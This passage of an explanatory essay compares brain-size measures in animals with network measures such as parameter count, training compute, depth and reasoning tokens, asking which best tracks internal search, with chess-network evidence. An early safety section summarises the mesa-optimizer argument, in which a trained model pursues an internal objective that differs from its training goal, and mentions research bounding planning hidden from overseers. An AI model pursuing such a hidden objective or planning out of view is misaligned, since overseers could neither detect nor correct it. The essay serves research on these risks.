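# Parameter count, training compute, depth and inference-time computation as AI analogues of brain size

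## Brain size, network capacity and internal search

Biologists use an animal's brain size or neuron count as a rough measure of how flexibly the animal can think and plan. The size of an artificial neural network can be measured in several ways: by its number of adjustable parameters, the amount of arithmetic used to train it, its number of processing stages, or the time it can spend on a problem. If larger brains go with more flexible planning in some groups of animals, which of these should a researcher use to make the same comparison in neural networks?

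A neural network consists of simple linked units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the weight of its link, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Training adjusts the weights. In most networks the units form layers. The first layer works on the input, the next works on what the first produced, and so on up to the output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each forward pass produces one more token, which is added to the input for the next pass.

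Five measures of such a network are candidates for the part that brain size plays in animals:

- Parameter count, written N, is the number of learned weights.
- Training compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).
- Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before.
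- Recurrent iterations are repeated applications of the same weights to the network's own hidden state, meaning the numbers it carries internally from one step to the next.
- Reasoning tokens are text that a model writes for itself before it answers, also called its chain of thought.

### Searching a maze and remembering one

Because "planning" can mean many things, this section focuses on internal search, a computation inside a trained system that generates several candidate plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects among them. A system can instead use a learned heuristic, a rule stored in its weights that maps a situation to a good action without comparing alternatives at run time.

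Suppose a maze has ten forks in a row, each with two branches, giving 1,024 routes, and only one route leads out. A system that searches will generate routes, work out where each would end, and take the one that leads out. A system with a heuristic may store ten turns (left, left, right and so on) and follow them. Both walk straight to the exit, so an onlooker could not tell them apart.

Moving the exit of a maze will usually show whether a system is searching for a route or repeating stored turns, because a searching system finds the new route while the stored turns lead into a dead end. Finding the new exit only suggests search, though, because some heuristics generalize very well. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect, even an unfamiliar one, without comparing routes.

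The two methods also need different resources. Using ten stored turns takes little space and almost no time. Checking 1,024 routes takes a lot of time if one machine checks them in turn, or a lot of machinery if many copies check them at once. Cleverer algorithms reduce the work by abandoning dead ends early, but they still have to store partial routes and do some steps in order. We can therefore reasonably expect both size and time to matter for search, though neither guarantees it.

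### Why the question comes up in AI safety

A system that searches may be searching for something other than what its makers wanted. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms for this worry. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so behaviour alone is not enough to identify one. The paper calls a trained model that fits this definition a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because it sits below another optimizer, the training process.

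Training evaluates a network by its outputs, which leaves open what objective, if any, the network uses to produce them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may still go to the doors, or it may navigate competently to whatever is red. An agent with a list of stored turns would get lost. Inner alignment is the problem of making the model's internal objective match the one used in training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, applies the argument to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, including models that only predict the next word.

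People who oversee a model also want to know how much planning it could do without their seeing it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) offer measures of unwritten reasoning for this purpose.

### When training should produce a search

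Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether training produces internal search depends largely on the task. Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training does not favor search for that game, however large the network. Because a network can score perfectly without searching, capacity for search and general ability need separate treatment. By contrast, the best chess and Go programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search.

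A toy model in the same paper explains the difference. Measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the remaining options, so that picking one route out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and it faces K kinds of situation that each call for a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of search at run time costs f(x) bits. Training spreads what is left over all K situations as ready-made heuristics. Each situation then gets a share of the heuristics plus the whole of the network's own search, and the best amount of search is

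$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{K}+x\right]$$

The best amount of search, x*, is the point at which one more bit of search takes exactly K bits of training to build, or f′(x*) = K. If each further bit takes more training than the last, more varied tasks favour more search. For example, if f(x) = x², a function chosen arbitrarily, the best amount is 5 bits with K = 10 kinds of situation and 50 bits with K = 100.

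P does not appear in that condition. It matters only because it must be at least f(x*), which is 25 bits for 10 kinds of situation and 2,500 bits for 100. Past that point, extra training improves the heuristics and adds no search. The model is crude, as Hubinger and colleagues admit, but it gives a reason not to treat the amount of training as a measure of the amount of search. They add that x is also limited by the computation available to the network when it runs.

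They define model capacity as the range of algorithms that training could find, and claim that more capacity makes a mesa-optimizer more likely if the task rewards one. Their examples of high capacity are recurrent networks, which feed earlier results back into themselves, and neural Turing machines, which have a memory they can read and write. These networks can perform a wider range of computations, but don't necessarily have more weights. A lookup table that learns a separate answer for every input will never be a mesa-optimizer, however large it is.

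Network size has two opposing effects on whether training produces an internal search. Size puts a hard limit on how complex a function the network can represent, so a network can be too small to hold a search. But limited capacity also favours compression, and a search procedure can be a compact substitute for a long list of answers. For example, the turns through one very long maze take more room to write down than a general method for solving mazes, so pressure towards short descriptions could produce a search even if training used only that maze. By the same reasoning, a network with plenty of room for the list is under less pressure to develop a search.

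Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely in networks that can save intermediate results and return to them, because these networks have longer to finish a computation. A penalty on running time should make search less likely, because it favours networks whose answers were worked out in advance during training. They speculatively conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Gradient descent may also be unable to reach a search algorithm, because it proceeds by small improvements and much of the algorithm may have to be in place before any of it improves performance.

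In 2019 these were only theoretical arguments, which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave instead of examples. Researchers have since found networks that learned to plan, including a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a chess network that learned to look ahead to the consequences of future moves. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites the chess result as a reason to look for similar mechanisms in language models.

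### From brain volume to neuron counts

Comparative biologists have also had to choose a measure, and over the decades they have changed their minds more than once. Brain volume is a fairly good guide to cognitive skill among related animals. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) cites evidence from primates, cetaceans, birds and insects that the larger-brained species within a group show more cognitive skills. Brain volume is a poor guide across groups. Crows and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams and perform about as well on a wide range of tests as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams.

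Some of those tests concern planning. Ravens will refuse a small immediate reward, choose a tool or a token instead, and use it or trade it the next day for something better. New Caledonian crows plan sequences of tool use while keeping track of tools that are out of sight. This looks like internal search, but the difficulty with the maze applies to birds too, and an onlooker sees only the behaviour. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, mention a revived debate over whether birds and non-human mammals use internal models of the world at all, but they see no serious challenge to the view that some animals do.

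Large bodies need more brain to run them, so biologists tried correcting brain size for body size. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the mass expected for its body size. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) points out that humans rank far ahead on this scale, at 7 to 8, and that the rest of the ranking is odd. The African elephant scores 1.3, much like a camel or a squirrel, and capuchin monkeys score above the great apes.

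*Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* reports that absolute brain size predicts cognitive ability better than EQ does among primates. That result is shaky because body size predicted ability even better in the same analysis, and the ability scores were inaccurate and incomplete. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* describes a strong relation between absolute brain size and self-control, and suggests that correcting for body size hides changes in brain organization that come with a larger brain.

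Counting neurons clears up part of the confusion. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compiles neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons in its brain, about half as many as a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird. Birds also keep a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cerebral cortex. A rook's brain weighs the same as a marmoset's but has three times as many pallial neurons. Across 111 bird species, the number of pallial neurons was the best predictor of complex cognition. The figures below for birds and chimpanzees come from Güntürkün and colleagues, and those for elephants and humans come from Herculano-Houzel and colleagues.

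| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in pallium or cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | up to 25 g | 1.2 billion |
| Kea (a parrot) | up to 25 g | 1.28 billion |
| African elephant | about 4,600 g | 5.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 7.4 billion |
| Human | about 1,500 g | 16.3 billion |

The elephant is the hard case for linking cognition to neuron count. Its brain has 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, where Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest they may serve the trunk and the animal's very low-pitched calls. Elephants therefore rank above humans in total neurons but below chimpanzees in cortical neurons. This fits very poorly with the group's earlier proposal that the combined number of neurons in cortex and cerebellum is the best correlate of cognition, so the argument now relies on the cortex alone. Revising the measure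 is legitimate, but one that changes after each surprising animal deserves some suspicion.

Ravens and keas are also hard to explain by neuron count, because they perform as well as chimpanzees with about a sixth as many pallial neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues narrow the count further, to associative neurons, which lie between the sensory and motor systems. Crows have about as many of these as chimpanzees have neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Güntürkün and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair, because chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

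Biologists still disagree about how much neuron counts reveal about intelligence. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* calls the number of pallial neurons the strongest known anatomical correlate of cognition, and uses it to place whales between monkeys and great apes, provided their neural connections are otherwise comparable. Caspar and colleagues reject similar inferences about *Tyrannosaurus rex*. They note that neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, so a high count in a large animal need not reflect greater intelligence. They also note that small-brained fish show several abilities once credited only to large-brained animals.

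### Wiring and time

In *The Relationship between Cognition and Brain Size or Neuron Number*, Barron and Mourmourakis (2024) find that the correlations are noisy and weaken as more distantly related groups of animals are added to the sample. If neuron number were what mattered, a wider sample should make its effect easier to see. They explain the result by the fact that neurons act through circuits. Extra neurons may form a new pathway, an additional layer or a different pattern of connections. Models of networks suggest that each of these affects cognition differently, but a neuron count does not distinguish between them.

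Evidence from insects supports this point. *Are bigger brains better?* (2009) cites network models in which a sense of number, attention and something like categorization need very few neurons. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* goes further, objecting to the view that a brain region is a general computing device that differs between species mainly in its capacity. Neuron count may still matter, however. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* suggests that a brain with too few neurons has to use each one for several concepts, which makes any one concept harder to use.

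Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, sort nervous systems by control flow, the route information takes from sensation to action. Information flows mostly one way in a nematode worm, while in an insect it also loops back. Looping signals can persist for a while, which gives the animal a new kind of working memory, and the output of one step can feed into the next. Barron and colleagues credit such recurrent brains with an elementary ability to model the consequences of choices. Internal search needs that ability because it involves choosing among plans by their predicted outcomes.

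Several of the same researchers then tested the idea on artificial networks. In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to distinguish strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar from strings that broke it. The networks had 32 to 512 neurons and up to three layers, and the analysis held both numbers constant. Gated recurrent networks, which have extra components that control what they retain, beat feed-forward networks by 1.3 percentage points on the simplest grammar and by 3.7 on the most complex. Plain recurrent networks did worse than feed-forward ones on most of the grammars, probably because they are hard to train. Splitting the hidden layers into parallel streams, which Barron and colleagues had proposed as the next major step in brain evolution, did not improve performance overall.

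So wiring can matter at a fixed neuron count, though the gains were modest and the task was recognizing grammars rather than planning. The comparison also did not hold parameter count fixed, because a gated unit has roughly three times as many weights as a plain recurrent one.

The speed of neurons sets another limit. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, noted that intelligent activity seems to involve very few sequential steps, and Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, estimated the number. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons operate on a scale of a few milliseconds, so at five milliseconds a step, half a second allows a hundred sequential steps. The AI programs of the 1980s took millions of steps to do the same tasks and did them less well.

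Brains compensate for this by carrying out many operations in parallel, using about 100 billion neurons on the estimate that Feldman and colleagues used. But the number of neurons is also a limit. More than a million nerve cells carry signals from each eye, so a visual system with a separate unit for every pair of them would need about a million million units, ten times as many as the whole brain has. The ten-fork maze shows the trade-off between units and steps. With 1,024 checkers working in parallel, a search could finish in about ten steps, well within the hundred-step limit, while a single checker that followed every route in turn would need about ten thousand.

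A philosophy teaching page from the University of Hong Kong objects to the hundred-step rule because the number of steps depends on what counts as one, and because a symbolic program could also run in parallel. The second objection weakens the rule's original use as an argument for neural networks over symbolic programs, but it doesn't affect the limit on sequential steps. The first is more serious here, because any measure of serial depth needs a defined unit.

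The rule also applies only to quick decisions. In a minute, a person can take about 12,000 five-millisecond steps. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) describe extended thought as a serial program in which each step is massively parallel. Antikythera's *Ourselves* describes the cortex as shallow and full of loops compared with feed-forward image networks, which fits this account. Thinking for longer gives an animal more steps from the same neurons. The length of a step may also vary between species, since *Bird brains* suggests that small, closely packed neurons let birds process information faster.

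### Three tests for an AI counterpart

The animal evidence mixes up questions that a researcher working on networks can take apart. Three tests do most of the work.

A measure passes the limit test if too little of it prevents search or limits how large a search can be. For example, a phone with too little memory cannot run a route planner. Neuron number passes this test in brains, as the example of the eye shows, and so does the number of sequential steps.

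A measure passes the prediction test if more of it goes with more internal search, other things being equal. This test is stricter, because a phone with ample memory may still have no route planner. Better scores don't establish that there is more internal search, since a larger stock of heuristics can also raise them. The evidence from animals is weak. Pallial neuron counts predict complex cognition across many birds, but complex cognition is a broad category, and other things are seldom equal.

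A measure passes the separation test if an experimenter can change it without changing the rest. Biologists can rarely do this. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* found that even deliberate breeding for brain size also changes the number of neurons. This is much easier with networks, because an engineer can run the same weights for more iterations or allow the same model more reasoning tokens. Some network measures are still linked, though. In a network whose layers all have the same width, the number of weights grows with the number of layers times the square of the width. Doubling the layers therefore doubles the parameter count unless the engineer also makes each layer about 30 per cent narrower, in which case both depth and width have changed.

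### Candidate pairings

The most familiar proposal matches parameters with synapses, the connections between neurons, because learning changes both. But the biological findings concern neurons, and Kverková and colleagues note that biologists have too few measurements of connections to compare many species. Neuron counts and connection counts also scale differently. Doubling two fully connected layers from 1,000 to 2,000 units each raises the number of weights between them from one million to four million. A parameter count, like the elephant's whole-brain neuron count, also combines parts with different functions. It does not distinguish weights that store facts from weights that might carry out a search.

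The proposed counterpart of training compute is evolution together with learning over a lifetime. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how one optimizer can produce another, but they call it only "an evocative analogy". They note that evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain indirectly and with limited information, and that this favours compact solutions such as a general ability to plan. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it lacks this pressure. Training compute is also not a property of the finished network in the way that brain size is a property of an animal, and it can affect a search only through the weights that training produces.

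The most natural analogue of serial depth is the number of neural steps available for a quick decision, with layers corresponding to successive waves of firing. Some theory supports the idea that depth limits planning. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which look-ahead grows with the number of layers.

Recurrent iterations and reasoning tokens are both candidate AI analogues of thinking time. Recurrent iterations resemble the loops of the cortex, since the same components run again on their own results. Generating reasoning tokens is more like talking a problem through, because each step has to be put into words before the next can use it.

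Some evidence supports the pairing with tokens. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of tokens that models used on each question with the time people spent on it. Long questions slow people down and could produce a match by themselves, so the analysis removed the effect of length. The correlation remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two models from the same family did not alter how well their token counts tracked human effort, and it describes token count as a coarse proxy for the amount of computation. These correlations show that people and models slow down on the same problems, but response time does not reveal whether a person compared many options or followed one long line of thought.

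## Parameter count

Parameter count (N) is the number of learned weights in a network and the usual measure of its size. It stays the same however long the network runs.

### Weights, units and arithmetic

Most current language models are transformers, networks whose layers alternate between passing information among tokens (attention) and processing each token separately. The width of a transformer, d, is how many numbers it carries from layer to layer for each token. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) counts 12d² weights in a standard layer, with 4d² for attention and 8d² for the processing step after it. The paper's 20-layer transformer with d = 640 therefore has about 98 million weights (20 × 12 × 640²). Each layer has about 4.9 million weights but only a few thousand units. Published parameter counts (N) are not always comparable, because many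 researchers leave out the table that converts tokens into numbers.

An ordinary transformer uses every weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. A mixture-of-experts model needs fewer, because it divides many of its weights into groups called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. It therefore needs about 98 billion operations per token, while an ordinary transformer of that size would need about 2 trillion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral has since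 released the weights, so anyone can check the parameter count. Networks that loop through the same layers need more than 2N operations per token, because they use each weight several times.

Mistral Large 4's total parameter count limits how much the model can store. Its active parameter count, about 5 per cent of the total, limits how much of the model can contribute to planning by internal search in one forward pass.

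### Parameters and synapses

Parameters are usually compared with synapses rather than neurons because a weight, like a synapse, belongs to a connection. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, and estimates of the number of synapses per neuron range from about one thousand to ten thousand, which gives a total of between 16 and 160 trillion synapses. By this comparison, Mistral Large 4 is at most a sixteenth of the size of a human cortex, whereas comparing parameters with neurons would make it about sixty times the size.

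The comparison with synapses fails in several ways. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but a synapse sits in one place, so a brain needs separate synapses for the left and right of its visual field. A brain may therefore need many more connections to do the same job. Synapses also keep changing while an animal thinks, some of them within seconds. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers, so it has to keep a half-finished plan in its activations (the numbers passing through it) or in the text it writes, neither of which is included in N.

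### What a lower loss means

Researchers usually judge a larger language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave it 10 per cent scores 2.3, and one that gave it 50 per cent scores 0.7. The standard scaling law for the average loss, L, is

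$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- A·N^(−α) is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B·D^(−β) is the extra loss from limited data.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to a set of training runs. A and B set the size of the two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink.

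For ordinary transformers, Schwethelm and colleagues found α = 0.251. With α rounded to 0.25, doubling N multiplies the parameter term by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84, and halving the term takes 16 times as many weights. Their other constants are E = 1.56, A = 58, B = 150 and β = 0.267, though their data determine A and B only loosely. With these values, a model with 100 million weights and 10 billion training tokens has a predicted loss of 1.56 + 0.57 + 0.32 = 2.45. Doubling the weights lowers the predicted loss to 2.36, which raises the typical probability of the right next token from about 8.6 to 9.4 per cent.

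This improvement need not involve any planning, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most of them don't need a plan. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and a model learns to plan well enough to cut its loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. Its average loss falls by only 0.004, less than a twentieth of the drop from doubling N. A model could lower its loss far more by learning facts and common phrases. The loss would be more informative if researchers measured it only where a plan matters, such as on the first turn of a solved maze, but even there a good heuristic could lower it.

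A model with a lower loss also does not always reason better. Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons at equal training compute in which looped models had a higher loss than ordinary models and did worse on tests of factual knowledge, but matched or beat them on reasoning benchmarks.

### Why more weights help

The simplest argument for parameter count is that a larger network can store more. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) uses an earlier theory of how this affects loss. The theory assumes that a model learns many separate tasks, that each takes up the same capacity c, and that the model learns the most common ones first. A network with N weights then learns the N/c most common tasks. If the frequency of a task falls as a power of its rank, as word frequencies do in ordinary language, the loss from the remaining tasks falls as a power of N, which matches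 the parameter term in the loss law. On this account, extra weights add heuristics for rarer and rarer tasks, and the smooth improvement requires no search.

Stored knowledge can also make a search better. A chess player who judges positions accurately doesn't need to calculate as far ahead, and one who recognizes bad moves at once can ignore them. Similarly, in AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, a network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore future positions.

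Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured how much a larger network helps AlphaZero. They trained agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate parts of the board. The hidden layers were between 4 and 256 units wide, and the number of layers stayed constant. Playing strength, γ, is a number that determines the expected result of a game: a player's expected share of the points is its own γ divided by the sum of both players'. They found

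$$\gamma \propto N^{0.88}$$

for Connect Four, and an exponent of 0.87 for Pentago. Doubling N therefore multiplies strength by about 1.84, so the larger agent should take 65 per cent of the points. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, this is a gain of about 106 points. The trend flattened only when the agents approached perfect play.

These results are unusually clean, but they provide little evidence about internal search. Every agent ran 300 steps of tree search per move, so the experiment measured how well a larger network guides a search that programmers wrote. Larger networks also used more arithmetic at each step. When Neumann and Gros gave all agents the same computation per move, which allowed the small networks to search more, the advantage of size no longer held among the largest networks. They also found that a network's loss on positions labelled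 by a perfect or near-perfect solver poorly predicted how playing strength would scale.

In their 2024 study, playing strength rose and then fell as parameter count increased in two games, Oware and checkers. Many lines of play in these games lead to the same few endings, so late positions are among the most common in training. The larger agents predicted these late positions better but predicted the more important early positions worse. The Oware agents had not reached the limit of perfect play, because agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

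The Connect Four results in the same study suggest that the networks relied on stored evaluations. The networks evaluated common positions, which mostly come early in the game, more accurately than rare ones. But a conventional search program takes far longer to solve the common positions, because so much of the game remains. A network that computed its evaluations by searching should have been more accurate on the late positions.

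### Chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search program's skill a network could learn. They used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to rate every legal move in about 530 million positions from online games, then trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters on the resulting 15 billion ratings. To choose a move, their program uses the transformer to rate each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating. None of its code examines the opponent's replies. The table gives the results of their tournament and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each player solved.

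| Player | Tree search | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136M | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270M | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 27.6M, move suggestions only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 27.6M, 400 search steps | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against people playing fast games on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and because the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. Stockfish chose among the transformer's top five moves when all of them looked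 at least 99 per cent certain to win, because the transformer tended to play aimlessly in overwhelmingly won positions.

Memorized positions cannot explain the results, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But "without search" needs qualifying, because rating every legal move and picking the best is itself a search one move deep, as *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) points out about models of this type. Here, the moves are compared outside the network.

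In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million parameters that needs only one forward pass to choose a move. It treats each square of the board as a token and adapts its attention to the way the pieces move. It scored 2374 in a tournament where the 270-million-parameter transformer scored 2299, and it used about one fifty-sixth of the arithmetic per move. A network with an older, convolutional design was almost the same size, at 195 million parameters, but scored 2096 from a single pass, nearly 280 points below the new transformer.

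Even among DeepMind's own transformers, the largest may not be the strongest. *CHSM8* (2026) tested them against Stockfish and rated the 9-million-parameter network 2403, the 136-million network 2584 and the 270-million network 2505. That paper's three new models scored about 9 per cent on average against each of the two larger transformers, so doubling the parameter count seems to have gained little or nothing. These ratings are not comparable with the 2895 from Lichess because, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) warns, ratings from games between engines are on a different scale from those of human players.

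### A large network can replace search

As Hubinger and colleagues argued, a network with room for a long list of answers is under less pressure to search, but the list can be very long. For the maze with ten forks and 1,024 possible exits, a complete table of answers contains 10,240 turns. With twenty forks, it contains about 21 million. A program that tries routes one after another is barely longer for twenty forks than for ten, though it needs more time to run. Some of the networks in which researchers have found planning are very small.

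Chess engines show how far stored knowledge and search can substitute for each other. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network that, with the same weights, played at 1,658 Elo on its own and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. A much smaller network, trained to imitate it, reached 2,873 with the same number of searches, more than 1,200 points above the large network playing alone. In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaZero, with 27.6 million parameters and 400 search steps, also beat a transformer with ten times as many parameters and no tree search.

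Knowledge can also make up for a lack of search. *CHSM8* reports that two of its models, which chose each move in one forward pass, were about 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM, a rival network that did search. Searching had raised ChessLFM's rating by about 310 points and made it 30 times slower. Therefore, neither a player's results nor its number of weights shows how much it searches.

All these searches ran outside the network. A search inside a network would need some minimum number of weights, but none of these chess results shows that the minimum is near the size of current language models.

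### Stored heuristics or hidden search

DeepMind's transformer might play chess well because it stores a huge number of heuristics, because it learned to search inside each forward pass, or both. Ruoss and colleagues argue that it learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluations. But a network can approximate the results of a search without searching, just as a person can learn a multiplication table without adding.

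In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's moves, then tested it on variants of chess. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, over 99 per cent of its moves were legal. But against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it fell from third of six in ordinary chess to fifth in Chess960, and it came last in Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king. Against players on Lichess, its rating was about the same in ordinary chess and Chess960, perhaps because people also rely on familiar openings.

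These results are consistent with a network that relies on many heuristics, but they do not rule out a hidden search. A network that searched would still have to evaluate the positions it reached, and evaluations learned from ordinary chess might be less accurate in an unfamiliar game. Stronger evidence has to come from examining the network's internal computations.

Most of this evidence concerns Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. Researchers study its network without the tree search normally used with it. The version they examined first has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network represents later moves in a winning line, and that these representations affect its current move.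 The study found look-ahead along a single line, but did not test whether the network compares several lines, which internal search requires.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) addressed that question more directly in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They traced which internal features raised the probability of each of Leela's top two moves, and found that the two sets overlapped by only 7 per cent on average. Leela therefore seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position, though, it gave a probability of 36 per cent to a pawn capture and only 29 per cent to an immediate checkmate, which any reliable search, even one move deep, would have found.

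Leela can also find the right move in an intermediate layer and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the network's top move after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which this happened. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the late layers shifted towards safer moves. Counteracting this shift led the network to solve 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. In 97 per cent of them, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Comparing those estimates would have corrected nearly every mistake, so the network was evidently not making that comparison reliably within its forward pass.

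This evidence suggests that Leela combines look-ahead with heuristics, and that the heuristics sometimes override the look-ahead. It is still unclear whether Leela also searches. To show that it does, a researcher would need to find several candidate lines in the activations at once, change the predicted outcome of one, and see the network switch to another. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they made Leela treat a pawn as defended, which cut the probability of the checkmating capture from 29 to 9 per cent. But a simple rule against capturing defended pawns would produce the same change. A convincing test would use lines several moves long whose outcomes can't be predicted from any simple feature of the current board.

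### Isolating the effect of N

A strong correlation between parameter count and planning would not show that extra parameters cause better planning, because developers usually make larger networks wider and deeper and train them on more data. Google's larger Gemma 3 models are deeper, for example, and an earlier study of AlphaZero on the board game Hex increased width and depth together. A deeper network has more steps in which to search, and a wider one can carry more partial results from layer to layer.

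DeepMind's chess experiments show that networks with the same number of parameters can perform very differently depending on their depth. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers and adjusted the width to keep the parameter count constant. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 per cent with two layers, 40.5 with four, 79.5 with eight, 81.3 with sixteen and 79.5 with thirty-two. The drop at four layers is odd and may reflect a poor training run. The amount of data also matters. With only 10,000 training games, networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

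Parameter count, like brain volume, predicts ability better among close relatives than across distant groups. Monroe and colleagues trained networks called Maia-3 to predict the moves people play in chess. Accuracy rose from 55.4 per cent with 5 million parameters to 56.6 with 23 million and 57.1 with 79 million. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model listed at 175 billion parameters, scored 53.7 per cent. It had 35,000 times as many parameters as the smallest Maia-3 network, but presumably used most of them for things other than chess.

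Neumann and Gros varied only the width of their networks, which rules out depth as an explanation. But a wider network has both more stored weights and more room for intermediate results. A mixture-of-experts model could separate these two effects, because adding experts while sending each token to the same number of them raises the parameter count but leaves the width, the depth and nearly all the arithmetic per token unchanged. If models with more experts, trained on the same data, were better at finding new routes after the exit of a maze moved, the extra weights would be the likely cause. Researchers would still have to look inside the networks to learn whether those weights had improved a search or supplied better heuristics.

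## Training compute

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. Unlike parameter count, it does not describe the trained network itself, so two networks of the same size and shape can have very different values of C.

### Six operations per weight per token

During training, the computer spends the usual 2N operations per token on the forward pass, then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, because it makes two calculations per weight instead of one. The first gives the effect of the weight on the error. The second gives the effect of the number that the weight multiplied, which the computer needs for correcting earlier layers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore estimated the total at 6N operations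 per token. With D training tokens,

$$C \approx 6ND$$

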